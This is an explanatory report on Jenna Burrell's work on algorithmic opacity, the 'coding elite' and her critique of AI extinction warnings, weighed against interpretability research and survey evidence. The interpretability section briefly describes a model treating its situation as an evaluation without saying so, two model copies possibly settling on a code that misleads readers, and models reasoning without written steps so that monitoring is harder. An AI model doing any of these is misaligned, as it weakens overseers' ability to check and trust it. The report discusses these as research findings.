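# Jenna Burrell on opaque algorithms, AI power and existential-risk narratives

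## Who is Jenna Burrell, and why does she say algorithms are hard to understand?

Researchers who worry about artificial intelligence disagree over which of its dangers should come first. The AI safety community focuses mainly on severe harm from advanced systems, including people losing control of them. Its gravest concern is existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The AI ethics community works mainly on fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI in use, and studies present harms such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and exploited labour. Some people belong to both camps, but the two compete for money and government attention. Several writers on the ethics side argue that warnings of extinction draw concern away from people whom AI is hurting now. Jenna Burrell, a sociologist with a degree in computer science,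 took that side in a 2023 essay. She is best known for an earlier account of why people so often cannot tell how a computer reached a decision about them.

### From Cornell to Accra and Berkeley

Burrell has a bachelor's degree in computer science from Cornell University and a doctorate in sociology from the London School of Economics, according to Data & Society's profile *Jenna Burrell*. Before the doctorate, she worked at the chip maker Intel. Okune (2018), in *Jenna Burrell*, lists her title there as Application Concept Developer in the People and Practices Research group. She therefore had some experience building technology before she began studying the people who live with it.

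That study took her to Ghana. Her first book, *Invisible Users* (2012), describes young people outside the country's elite who used internet cafés in Accra. They went online largely to meet foreigners and collect contacts abroad, which had once been a privilege of the wealthy and the university-educated. Some attempted internet scams. Few designers of the websites they used had pictured anyone like them, and Burrell has continued to look at systems from the position of people their makers did not have in mind. She later studied Californians who had no internet connection or did not want one.

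Burrell was a professor in the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley, where she and her colleague Deirdre Mulligan directed the Algorithmic Fairness and Opacity Group. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting from an input to a result. The group began as a "working group", was meeting every two weeks by the academic year 2017–18, and was funded by a research gift from Google's Trust & Safety division. *Report from the first AFOG Summer Workshop* (Burrell, Mulligan and Kluttz, 2018) describes a day of panels that two Google employees helped to organise, under the theme "Algorithms are Opaque and Unfair: Now What?" The panellists doubted that a technical fix alone could make a decision fair, and noted that improving a platform for its users does not help the many people who never use a system but are affected by its decisions. The group later also offered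 training. *Grantee Spotlight* (cdrin, 2021), published by the think tank New America, reports that a 2020 grant paid for lectures and workshops for students who wanted to research algorithms in the public interest.

In August 2021 Burrell became director of research at Data & Society, a non-profit institute in New York that studies the social effects of technology. The post began as a one-year rotation during a leave from Berkeley, according to the Platform Economies Research Network's *Jenna Burrell joins Data & Society as Director of Research*. She has since left the post and is now an affiliate of the institute and a visiting researcher at the University of Tokyo. Data & Society describes her current interests as protecting human control and autonomy, and the chances of making technology more democratic. An AI safety researcher might also talk about protecting human control, but Burrell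 asks which humans have it. She and the sociologist Marion Fourcade coined the term "coding elite" for those who do.

### Three kinds of opacity

Burrell became known for her 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*, published in the journal *Big Data & Society*. The article is about machine learning, which means building a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Banks, search engines and email providers were already using such programs to sort people and messages. Burrell asked what makes these programs opaque, meaning that the people affected by their output cannot tell how or why it was reached. She argued that critics had been using the word "opacity" for three different problems, and that solving one may do nothing to solve the others.

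The most familiar problem is deliberate secrecy. A company hides its code from competitors, or a government agency hides its methods from the public. Sometimes there is a good reason for this, because a spam filter would be easy to beat if everybody knew its rules. The remedy is disclosure, but where publication would help cheats, an independent auditor can read the code in confidence and report on it.

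Another source of opacity is technical illiteracy. Most people cannot read code, so publishing it does little to help them understand an algorithm. Burrell proposes educating both the general public and groups such as journalists who might investigate algorithms on the public's behalf.

Burrell argued that a machine learning system could still be opaque even if a company published everything about it and the reader was an expert, because the way the system works at scale doesn't match the way people reason. Fitting a program to data means adjusting a great many numbers at once until there are few errors, and nothing in that process requires the numbers to correspond to any idea a person would use. Each line of the code may be clear, and a patient reader could look through the data, but the reader still couldn't interpret the fitted numbers, which the code produced from the data and no programmer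 wrote.

Burrell acknowledged that her remedies for the mismatch were less straightforward. Organisations could avoid machine learning in some critical uses, build simpler models with fewer inputs, or add a component that gives users an approximate explanation. They could also test only the results, for instance by checking whether a system treats one group worse than another. This last option is a considerable concession, because people would look for harm without first understanding how the system works.

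### A digit reader and a spam filter

To make this claim concrete, Burrell looked inside two small working programs of the sort that students build in a first course.

One was a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which passes a number to the next layer. The input is a small picture of a digit, with one number for each pixel's shade of grey. Each unit in the middle, or "hidden", layer multiplies each of these numbers by a separate weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a number in a fixed range. Ten output units, one for each digit from 0 to 9, do the same with the hidden layer's results, and the digit with the highest output is the network's answer. Training starts from random weights. The program compares the network's answers with the correct labels for thousands of pictures, and after each comparison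 it adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error.

Burrell drew pictures of the hidden units' weights in a neural network that reads digits well, and found mottled patches of light and dark that matched no stroke a person would name. A person would probably mention closed loops when explaining how to tell an 8 from a 3, so one might expect one hidden unit to detect loops, another horizontal bars and another diagonals. Even a toy network of this kind, with 400 pixels and 25 hidden units (a common classroom size), has 10,000 weights between those two layers alone.

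It would be easy to conclude that hidden layers are the culprit, and that a simpler method would be transparent. The spam filter is there to block that conclusion. It has no hidden layer, and anyone can print out its whole content as a list of words with a number beside each. (It is a linear support vector machine, a method that looks for the boundary leaving the widest gap between two classes of examples.) The filter first cuts words down to their stems, so that "remove" and "removed" count as one. Then it notes which words on its list occur in a message, ignoring their order, and adds up the weights:

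score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x is 1 if a word occurs and 0 if it does not, w is that word's weight, and b is a constant that the program also learns from its examples. The program labels a message as spam if the total is above zero.

The heaviest weights in Burrell's spam filter, rounded to two decimals, include "our" at 0.50, "click" at 0.46, "remove" at 0.42, "guarantee" at 0.38 and "visit" at 0.37. "Please" has a weight of 0.26. If a neighbour writes "Please visit our garden", and "garden" is not on the filter's word list, the words add 0.26 + 0.37 + 0.50 = 1.13 to the spam score, before the constant is included. Word order doesn't affect the score, so "Our garden visit please" would get the same result.

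Nothing here is hidden, and a schoolchild could do the arithmetic, but that doesn't explain why "our" should be the most suspicious word. Nobody chose its weight. In the emails that trained this filter, a high weight on "our", combined with all the other weights, happened to separate the two piles well. The weight doesn't even measure the word by itself. If the list had left out "click" or "visit", training would probably have settled on a different weight for "our", because the weights of words that appear together depend on one another.

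Burrell compared this with how a person reads the "Nigerian 419" scam, in which a stranger offers a share of a fortune in return for help and usually a fee. (The number refers to a section of Nigeria's criminal code.) A person recognises the story and can point out that strangers do not give away millions. The filter treats the email as a bag of words, without recognising a story, and may still classify it correctly.

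The list of weights does provide one sort of explanation. It shows the neighbour that deleting "our" would lower the total from 1.13 to 0.63, which is useful to somebody who only wants the message to arrive. But it doesn't justify the filter's decision. If the neighbour asks whether the filter was right to treat the message as suspicious, "because you wrote *our*" doesn't answer the question. Justification seems to be the kind of reason that matters for Burrell's argument, and it is also the kind that matters when the decision is about a loan.

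Even a spam filter can affect something more important than a garden visit. The word "Nigeria" was neutral in Burrell's filter, but AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated systems, found a different result when it sent test emails through several commercial providers. Microsoft Outlook put a Nigerian student's internship application in the spam folder, while the same email without the word "Nigeria" reached the inbox. The other providers' filters did not do this. AlgorithmWatch observes that an Outlook engineer is unlikely to have written a rule against Nigeria. Microsoft declined to comment. A student in this position would face two of Burrell's problems together, because the company keeps the filter secret and, even if it didn't, the student might find only a number rather than an explanation.

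### What researchers can now read inside a model

Ten years later, the systems in question include large language models, which produce text and have billions of weights. Researchers in a field called interpretability try to work out what goes on inside them. Their results are the best available test of the mismatch that Burrell described, and some are evidence against her view.

As late as 2023, research results supported Burrell's view that algorithms are hard to understand. An Anthropic study of a small language model gave its median neuron (one unit in a layer) an interpretability score of 0 out of 14, and an OpenAI project could make sense of about 1.7% of neurons. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, cites both figures in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and now thinks the pessimism about understanding neurons was a mistake. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire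 and has done preliminary audits of one open model, Qwen3-32B. From these he estimates that, at either extreme of a neuron's activity, one main function accounts for roughly 90% of what the neuron does. He calls this a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on the threshold for counting weak activity.

Cammarata's work on image recognition is closer to Burrell's digit reader. Early researchers studied a network called InceptionV1 closely but could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If that is right, some of the mottled patches in Burrell's pictures may be due more to the crude design of a classroom network than to machine learning itself.

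In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen language model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents run experiments on single neurons and write a short description of each. Given a description, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. That figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the comparison was with random text, most of which has nothing to do with any given neuron. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's activity with a simulation based on its description, which recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The use of agents matters as much to Burrell's argument as these results do, because she assumed that a human would have to read the weights, and here machines study the neurons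 and summarize them for people.

Not everyone accepts this optimistic view. The Information called Cammarata's work controversial in the title of its article, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) start from the view he rejects, that networks pack more concepts into their units than the units can hold separately. They explain why understanding a model's parts may not be enough to understand the whole. The parts all communicate through a channel too narrow to keep them separate, so two parts that never act together in practice can still have a large weight between them. That weight looks like a mechanism, but it is useless to the model or even harmful.

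Even if Cammarata is entirely right, understanding each part of a model may not be enough to explain its decisions. Each part of the spam filter is a word with a clear meaning, but it was still hard to understand how the words added up to a result. A language model with a good label on every neuron would be a great advance on the digit reader, but someone who asked why it turned down an application might still get a list of labels and amounts.

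Other researchers try to translate a model's internal state directly into sentences, without first breaking it into parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. The first turns an activation, the list of numbers that makes up the model's state at one point, into a text. The second reconstructs the numbers from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, on the theory that a text from which the numbers can be recovered must contain the information in them. The texts showed that the model had inferred a user's gender or occupation from context. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they also revealed cases in which the model treated its situation as an evaluation without saying so.

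In one case the method came close to giving a reason in the ordinary sense. An early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the translations helped Anthropic trace this to the training data responsible, a cause that engineers can act on. But the training rewards rebuilding the numbers and does not directly reward truth. Two copies of a model could in principle settle on a text that works as a code between them and misleads a human reader. Anthropic concedes that it cannot directly check an explanation, because nobody knows independently what an activation encodes, so its researchers confirm important findings by other methods.

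Researchers also don't know how much of a model's activity could ever be put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found a privileged set of concepts that a model can report and reason with, alongside a much larger volume of automatic processing. Asking the model does not resolve the uncertainty. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran a year's worth of experiments on whether models can detect concepts that researchers plant in their activations, and concluded that other factors explain much of the apparent self-knowledge.

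The leading laboratories have changed their aims accordingly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on practical problems, as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. A year later Anthropic's team made a similar change, which Lindsey (2026) describes in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Its long-term goal had been to break models down into interpretable components and explain how these produce behaviour. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It needs to detect when models misbehave and find out why. Anthropic already monitors models with tools that translate their internal activity into text, but does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

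One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that language models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. For a while, it seemed to offer the readable explanation that the spam filter Burrell discussed in 2016 lacked, because models wrote out their reasoning in plain English before answering. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the steps down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

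The mismatch has narrowed since 2016. Researchers can often tell what a neuron responds to and which concepts are active at a given moment, and they can occasionally trace an odd behaviour to its source. They cannot fully explain how a large model arrived at an answer, or be sure that a fluent description of its state is true. Nearly all of this benefits developers. Burrell defined opacity from the position of the person who receives the decision, and that person has no access to a commercial model's activations. Secrecy, which she wanted to keep separate from the mismatch, matters again here because a company that can partly interpret its own model does not have to share what it finds.

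### How much must a critic understand?

On 27 May 2025, Burrell gave the keynote at a one-day event on automated decisions in Asia. Its title began with "How the machine thinks", like that of her 2016 paper, and its announced subject was how people of different cultures communicate now that large language models have arrived. The ADM+S Centre's *Inter-Asia Perspectives on Automated Decision-Making and Society* lists the questions she planned to address, with examples from West Africa and Japan. They include whether a computational system will ever understand cultural context, and whether language models could help people communicate across language barriers or might erode languages and cultures. Two other questions return to concerns from the 2016 paper: how deeply people need to understand an algorithmic system to criticise it, and which tasks they can safely automate.

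Burrell examined the inner workings of the programs she discussed in her 2016 article, which makes it much more convincing. But the article's own list of remedies suggests that critics can often test an algorithm without doing this. AlgorithmWatch showed how the word "Nigeria" affected Outlook's filtering of a student's application by sending the email twice, with and without the word, and didn't need to see the filter's weights. Such a test can't establish why the filter behaves as it does, or whether it will treat the next applicant the same way. That may be a good reason not to automate decisions that matter more than filtering email.

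## Who holds power over AI, in her account?

In *The Society of Algorithms*, a 2021 review article in the *Annual Review of Sociology*, Burrell and Fourcade argue that a new class, the coding elite, has gained power by holding and controlling data and software. Its members include programmers as well as technology executives, investors and computer science professors, who often move between these positions.

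Burrell and Fourcade place the cybertariat beneath the coding elite. These are the poorly paid or unpaid people whose work produces and refines the data that algorithms need. The word comes from the labour scholar Ursula Huws and combines "cyber" with "proletariat". Some of these workers label pictures for a wage, so that a program can learn to tell a cat from a dog. Others work without noticing, as when a website asks visitors to prove they are human by clicking on every square with a traffic light. Those clicks can then serve as labels for an image recogniser.

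The argument draws a good deal on Marx. His factory owner profited from workers who did not own the machines, and here data sets and software take the place of the machines. A company pays the labeller once for each label, or not at all, but it keeps the program trained on the labels and can sell its services for years. Burrell and Fourcade call this extracting labour, and the word "extracting" implies an unfair exchange. That description is easier to accept for a labeller on two dollars an hour than for somebody who gives up data in return for free maps and email.

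### From medical bills to medical care

Burrell and Fourcade then turn to education, medicine, credit and criminal justice, where organisations all use mathematical optimization. This means picking a quantity to make as large or as small as possible and having a computer search for the best way to do it. The two sociologists think this strengthens actuarial decision-making, in which an institution treats people according to their predicted risk or cost, as an insurer does.

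Medicine has an unusually well-documented case, because Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained both the data and the predictions of a program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care, which they describe in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The program had no information about race. It used past insurance claims to predict how much each patient would cost in the coming year, and hospitals treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need. Patients in the top 3% qualified for the extra care automatically.

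Less money goes to Black patients than to equally ill white patients, about $1,800 a year less in this data, partly because Black patients have worse access to care. The program learned this pattern accurately and gave Black patients lower scores. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that giving equally sick people an equal chance would have raised the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

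Choosing cost as the thing to predict was enough to cause this, and someone could make that choice without disliking Black patients or knowing how to code.

### Do coders rule?

Burrell and Fourcade write that legitimacy has passed from the professional to the "coder-king" and, increasingly, to the algorithm. A social scientist who counts both of them as colleagues objects to this in *How is digitization changing work?*, a post in the newsletter Computing and Society. The critic agrees that software has changed almost every job, but thinks Burrell and Fourcade conclude too quickly from this that coders rule. Employers were rationalising work long before computers. Programmers may have little say over what a product does, because other people talk to customers and decide which features to build. Workers also don't always use software as its designers intended, as the sociologists Sarah Brayne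 and Claire Maiers found among police officers and clinicians in neonatal intensive care.

The critic also wonders why sociologists, who used to be suspicious of the professions' control over their own fields, now want to defend it. This seems a fair question, since a doctor's unaided judgement can be biased too.

Another question in the post is whether professionals must follow an algorithm's output or can treat it as advice. In the hospital case, doctors could recommend patients who scored below the automatic cut-off, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors' choices corrected only a small part of the bias. So an advisory algorithm can do much of the harm that a binding one would. The case still supports the critic's larger point, because the harm came from a cost target familiar to insurers, and it is hard to attribute that harm to the power of programmers.

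The name "coding elite" looks even less apt in 2026. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, October 2026) cites a securities filing in which Anthropic reported that its engineers increasingly direct and review the work of its model, Claude. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to the filing. If power came from knowing how to code, it should now be spreading, because anyone with a subscription can ask a model to write a program.

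Power seems to have stayed with the owners instead. University computer scientists can code as well as anyone, and less than a decade ago they needed only a handful of specialised chips to train a language model. By 2025 a leading model took more than 100,000 chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Academics fell behind despite their skill because they did not own the computers. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* therefore focuses on companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta.

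Skilled staff do have some leverage. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. It is unclear whether they could do this again now that models write so much of the code. Burrell and Fourcade counted investors and executives among the coding elite, so their account allows for power that comes from owning models, data and computing. But it puts investors and junior programmers in the same class, which is too broad to settle which of them is in charge.

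### Labellers, lawyers and national income

The cybertariat has changed too. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in January 2023 that workers in Kenya took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT less toxic. The researcher Shazeda Ahmed said in Justin Hendrix's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that some data workers even believe the industry's story of progress, though they may never benefit from it.

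As models improved, however, companies began to need data from people with expertise the models lacked. Mercor, which recruits such people, said in October 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. A lawyer earning that much is not poorly paid, even if the work helps to automate the lawyer's own job. The term "cybertariat" still describes the Kenyan labellers well, but it no longer covers everyone who produces training data.

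Labour's share of national income has fallen in the United States, as it should if the owners of AI were gaining at the expense of workers in general. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The full year may be the first below 50% since records began in 1929.

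This is consistent with Burrell and Fourcade's argument but weak evidence for it. Labour's share also fell in the 2000s, before language models could write code, and economists have pointed to trade, weaker unions and dominant companies as well as technology. The statistic also doesn't separate the two classes. An Anthropic engineer's salary counts towards labour's share, a freelance labeller's earnings generally count as business income, and a labeller in Kenya doesn't appear in American figures.

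### Papers without a home

Burrell has also argued that the industry's power affects what researchers can say about it. In April 2024 she and Jacob Metcalf, who runs an AI research programme at Data & Society, edited *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal *First Monday*.

Burrell told Hendrix that she had submitted a paper to a conference, which rejected it but sent useful reviews. She asked around and found other people with unpublished work about power in AI. The contributors then reviewed one another's papers. Metcalf said he and Burrell also asked for earlier reviewers' comments, to see why the papers were having trouble. Many reviewers had objected to naming power, or had found a paper too negative about the field or too ready to generalise. He thought these criticisms were unfair to work that drew on history and sociological evidence.

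In *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) reach the much broader conclusion that a few rich and powerful people in the industry, and their ideology, seem to limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. These people's power therefore includes shaping discussion of the industry, and computer scientists cannot name that power in their own field.

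The issue has seven contributions, including Burrell's own on automated decisions. Metcalf and his co-authors ask how large numbers of people could take part in designing AI. Social researchers learn what a community wants through close local work, but companies offer the same language model to everyone. Metcalf admits that he and his colleagues have no solution. Abeba Birhane, Jelle van Dijk and Frank Pasquale argue against rights for robots. They compare such rights to those of corporations, and fear that robot rights would protect the makers of harmful machines from liability.

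### How the AI safety community sustains itself

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) study the AI safety community's epistemic culture, its shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge. They examine online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions, and conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into one community. Some of its members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and others from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

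The study began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, the grant-maker of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said she and her colleagues saw that recruits came mostly from computing, mathematics, physics and philosophy, and read the same few books. She said philanthropies and technology billionaires paid for much of the work, and that researchers posted results on forums without peer review and quickly built on them. So a student could join a reading group, take career advice, win a prize and publish research without having to persuade an outsider.

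Kevin Frazier, a law professor, thinks the AI safety community is too varied to dismiss as insular. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024), he points to members in many countries and professions. He also doubts the community's influence, since an open letter calling for a pause in AI development did nothing to slow that development. But he counts everyone who shares the community's worries as a member, including people who may never have used the label, and almost any group defined that way would look diverse.

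Ahmed and colleagues ask about money, training and publication, and the evidence on these mostly supports them. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, a funder with ties to effective altruism, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the publication had little to gain from reporting this. On LessWrong, the forum where many safety researchers post, moderators check every newcomer's first contributions by hand. *From paperclips to bombs* describes this gatekeeping and reports that 56.5% of LessWrong's users work in computing.

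None of this shows that the community is wrong about AI. Outsiders also contributed to its insularity. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that most academics had until recently written off the community's concerns as "very fringe". Safety researchers who found universities unreceptive and journals slow built their own places to publish. The contributors to the *First Monday* issue did something similar when they reviewed one another's papers, though on a far smaller budget.

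### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, blame a "bundle" of seven ideologies for the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human mental abilities. The seven are transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings. Extropians and cosmists hope to settle space and create new kinds of mind, and singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalism here means a community that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning.

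Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money, and histories of eugenics. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, describes the features they think the ideologies share. All are connected to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed. They promise utopia and warn of apocalypse, often with AGI as the cause of either. Gebru and Torres also find discriminatory attitudes in these circles, including a preoccupation with IQ, and trace tens of billions of dollars to their wealthy supporters. DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, argues in its own *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI are rooted in Anglo-American eugenics.

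They also object, as engineers, that nobody can design proper safety tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, so they recommend tools with a defined purpose. This objection would be worth considering even if transhumanism had no connection with eugenics. Burrell took the same point from the paper, telling Hendrix that people would have a better chance of understanding and controlling a program built only to diagnose disease.

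Torres told the same podcast that the profit motive is at most half of the explanation for the AGI race, and that DeepMind's founders were in the movement before they started the company. The movement's influence may well explain how the race began, but it is a less convincing explanation for why the race continues. As Torres also says, Google, Microsoft and Amazon invested billions because they expected a profit, and they could keep investing even if every transhumanist lost interest. Gebru and Torres concede that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views.

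In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan thinks the concept is useful up to a point. Brennan compares Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay would cost lives. An outsider might not notice that both assume AI will determine much of the future and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. But Brennan accuses Torres of treating people who accept one idea as if they accepted them all. An effective altruist, for example, can fear advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan also argues that the real disagreement is about facts, since someone who expects AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it whether or not they accept longtermism.

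That is a good reply to the idea of a single ideology. It largely doesn't address the history of eugenics, because Brennan is mostly answering Torres's other writing. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) offers a way to keep part of the criticism. It separates AI safety as a general concept from any one conception of it, much as people can value justice and disagree about what it requires. A critic can then reject a eugenic vision of the future and still want AI to be safe. The history of eugenics matters for a question like the one in *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on both *First Monday* articles and argues that the idea of humanity in these utopias leaves out Black people. That history can't establish whether an advanced system would escape human control.

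### Rejected or suppressed?

Brennan's complaint about Torres resembles some earlier reviewers' criticism that papers in the issue generalised too much. Brennan was writing for *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, and so was not a neutral judge. Still, a reader or reviewer can make this criticism in good faith, without trying to protect an industry.

The way Burrell found the papers is also a problem. She looked for work that had not been published, so she would not have come across similar work that had. Leading computer science conferences reject most submissions, on every subject. To show suppression, she and Metcalf would need to compare these papers with equally good ones that left power out, or find out whether reviewers with industry ties judged these papers more harshly. Some papers about power are accepted. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, by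 Birhane and colleagues, examined the growing ties between machine learning research and large technology companies, and it won an award at a computer science conference in 2022. The reviewers' comments suggest that some people in the field dislike the subject, but they don't show that nobody can raise it.

There is better evidence of suppression inside the companies. In 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove its employees' names. She lost her job in the dispute, though Google maintained that she had resigned. A computer science conference published the paper. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications. He said researchers who expected a refusal had little reason to start a project. A company can therefore limit what computer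 scientists publish without influencing reviewers.

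## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories wanted the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Altman, more than 100 AI professors, and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods behind modern AI. Burrell answered them a week later in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* (2023), published on the website Tech Policy Press.

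She had made a similar argument that February, before the statement existed. Gina Chua (2023) interviewed her by text message for the news site Semafor, in *Data & Society's Jenna Burrell thinks we're worrying about the wrong things*. Burrell said that the conversation about chatbots focused too much on the fear of machines replacing people. She was more worried about who was getting "extremely rich", and thought writers should perhaps be paid when companies trained models on their work. She didn't mention extinction. By June she was criticizing the fear of extinction instead of the fear of automation, but she was still worried about the concentration of wealth and power.

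The essay starts from an idea of Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell, who wrote a book about "ubiquitous computing", the plan to put sensors and small computers into everyday surroundings. They noticed that technologists kept describing a "proximate future" that was always about to arrive. This drew attention away from the present and excused the technologists from responsibility for it. Burrell says she now owns a washing machine with wifi and a speaker that keeps her shopping list, but life still involves chores.

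Burrell makes five claims about the extinction warning. She says that it draws attention away from problems such as racial bias in facial recognition, that it suits companies facing regulation, and that nobody can disprove it because it concerns something that hasn't happened. She also says that some of the people who make such predictions have been badly wrong before, and that talk of a machine's power hides the people who profit from the machine. These claims need separate tests because some could be true and others false.

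### Attention, laws and grants

Whether warnings about extinction crowd out other worries is partly a question about public opinion, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran a good experiment on it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports online surveys of 10,800 people in three rounds: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a catastrophic danger. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the round, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was, or how much it would matter.

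The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first round and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms should have fallen. They rose instead, by 0.18 points in the first round and 0.12 in the third, though the third-round rise could be chance after allowing for the number of hypotheses tested.

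One result did favour Burrell. In the second round, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after the same correction. But in the third round, people who had read about catastrophe rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent distraction. Their respondents thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, and job losses were among the harms that worried them most. A year earlier, Burrell had treated the fear of automation as the distraction, so people disagree about which worries count as present harms.

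The experiment doesn't show how talk of extinction affects legislators' time or research money. A survey respondent can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a committee with time for one hearing has to choose its subject, and a foundation can't spend the same million dollars twice. Legislators also listen to lobbyists and to one another, so a law on biased algorithms could stall even if the public remained just as worried about bias. And the control group had already lived through months of news about extinction, so five more headlines may have made little difference. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence about individuals, and leaves open the questions of funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

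Most of the data on those questions come from 2023, when the warnings first became prominent. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after that spring. With general interest in AI held constant, searches about existential risk had no clear effect on searches for most AI ethics researchers and organisations. The largest negative effect was on copyright, which Burrell had raised in the Semafor interview. An increase of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk was associated with a decrease of 0.3 standard deviations in interest in copyright. This is weak evidence, since people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

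Grants for AI ethics grew too. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, though without a timetable. But ChatGPT had made funders more interested in everything about AI, so money for AI ethics might have grown even more without the warnings of extinction.

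Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examined each premise of the distraction argument and found the argument largely unsupported. They point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but Newsom's decisions on the bills are public record. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data might do little to prevent extinction.

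The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 involved a clearer trade-off. Three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle current harms. This is a reasonable division of work, provided those governments do their part.

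Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, sees the same imbalance inside companies. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she complains that Anthropic's safety policy has always concentrated on distant catastrophes at the expense of harm from current technology, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 sets out three catastrophic threats, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. That focus is to be expected in a report on catastrophic risk. To show distraction, Khlaaf would need evidence that Anthropic's attention to catastrophes leads it to do less about ordinary errors.

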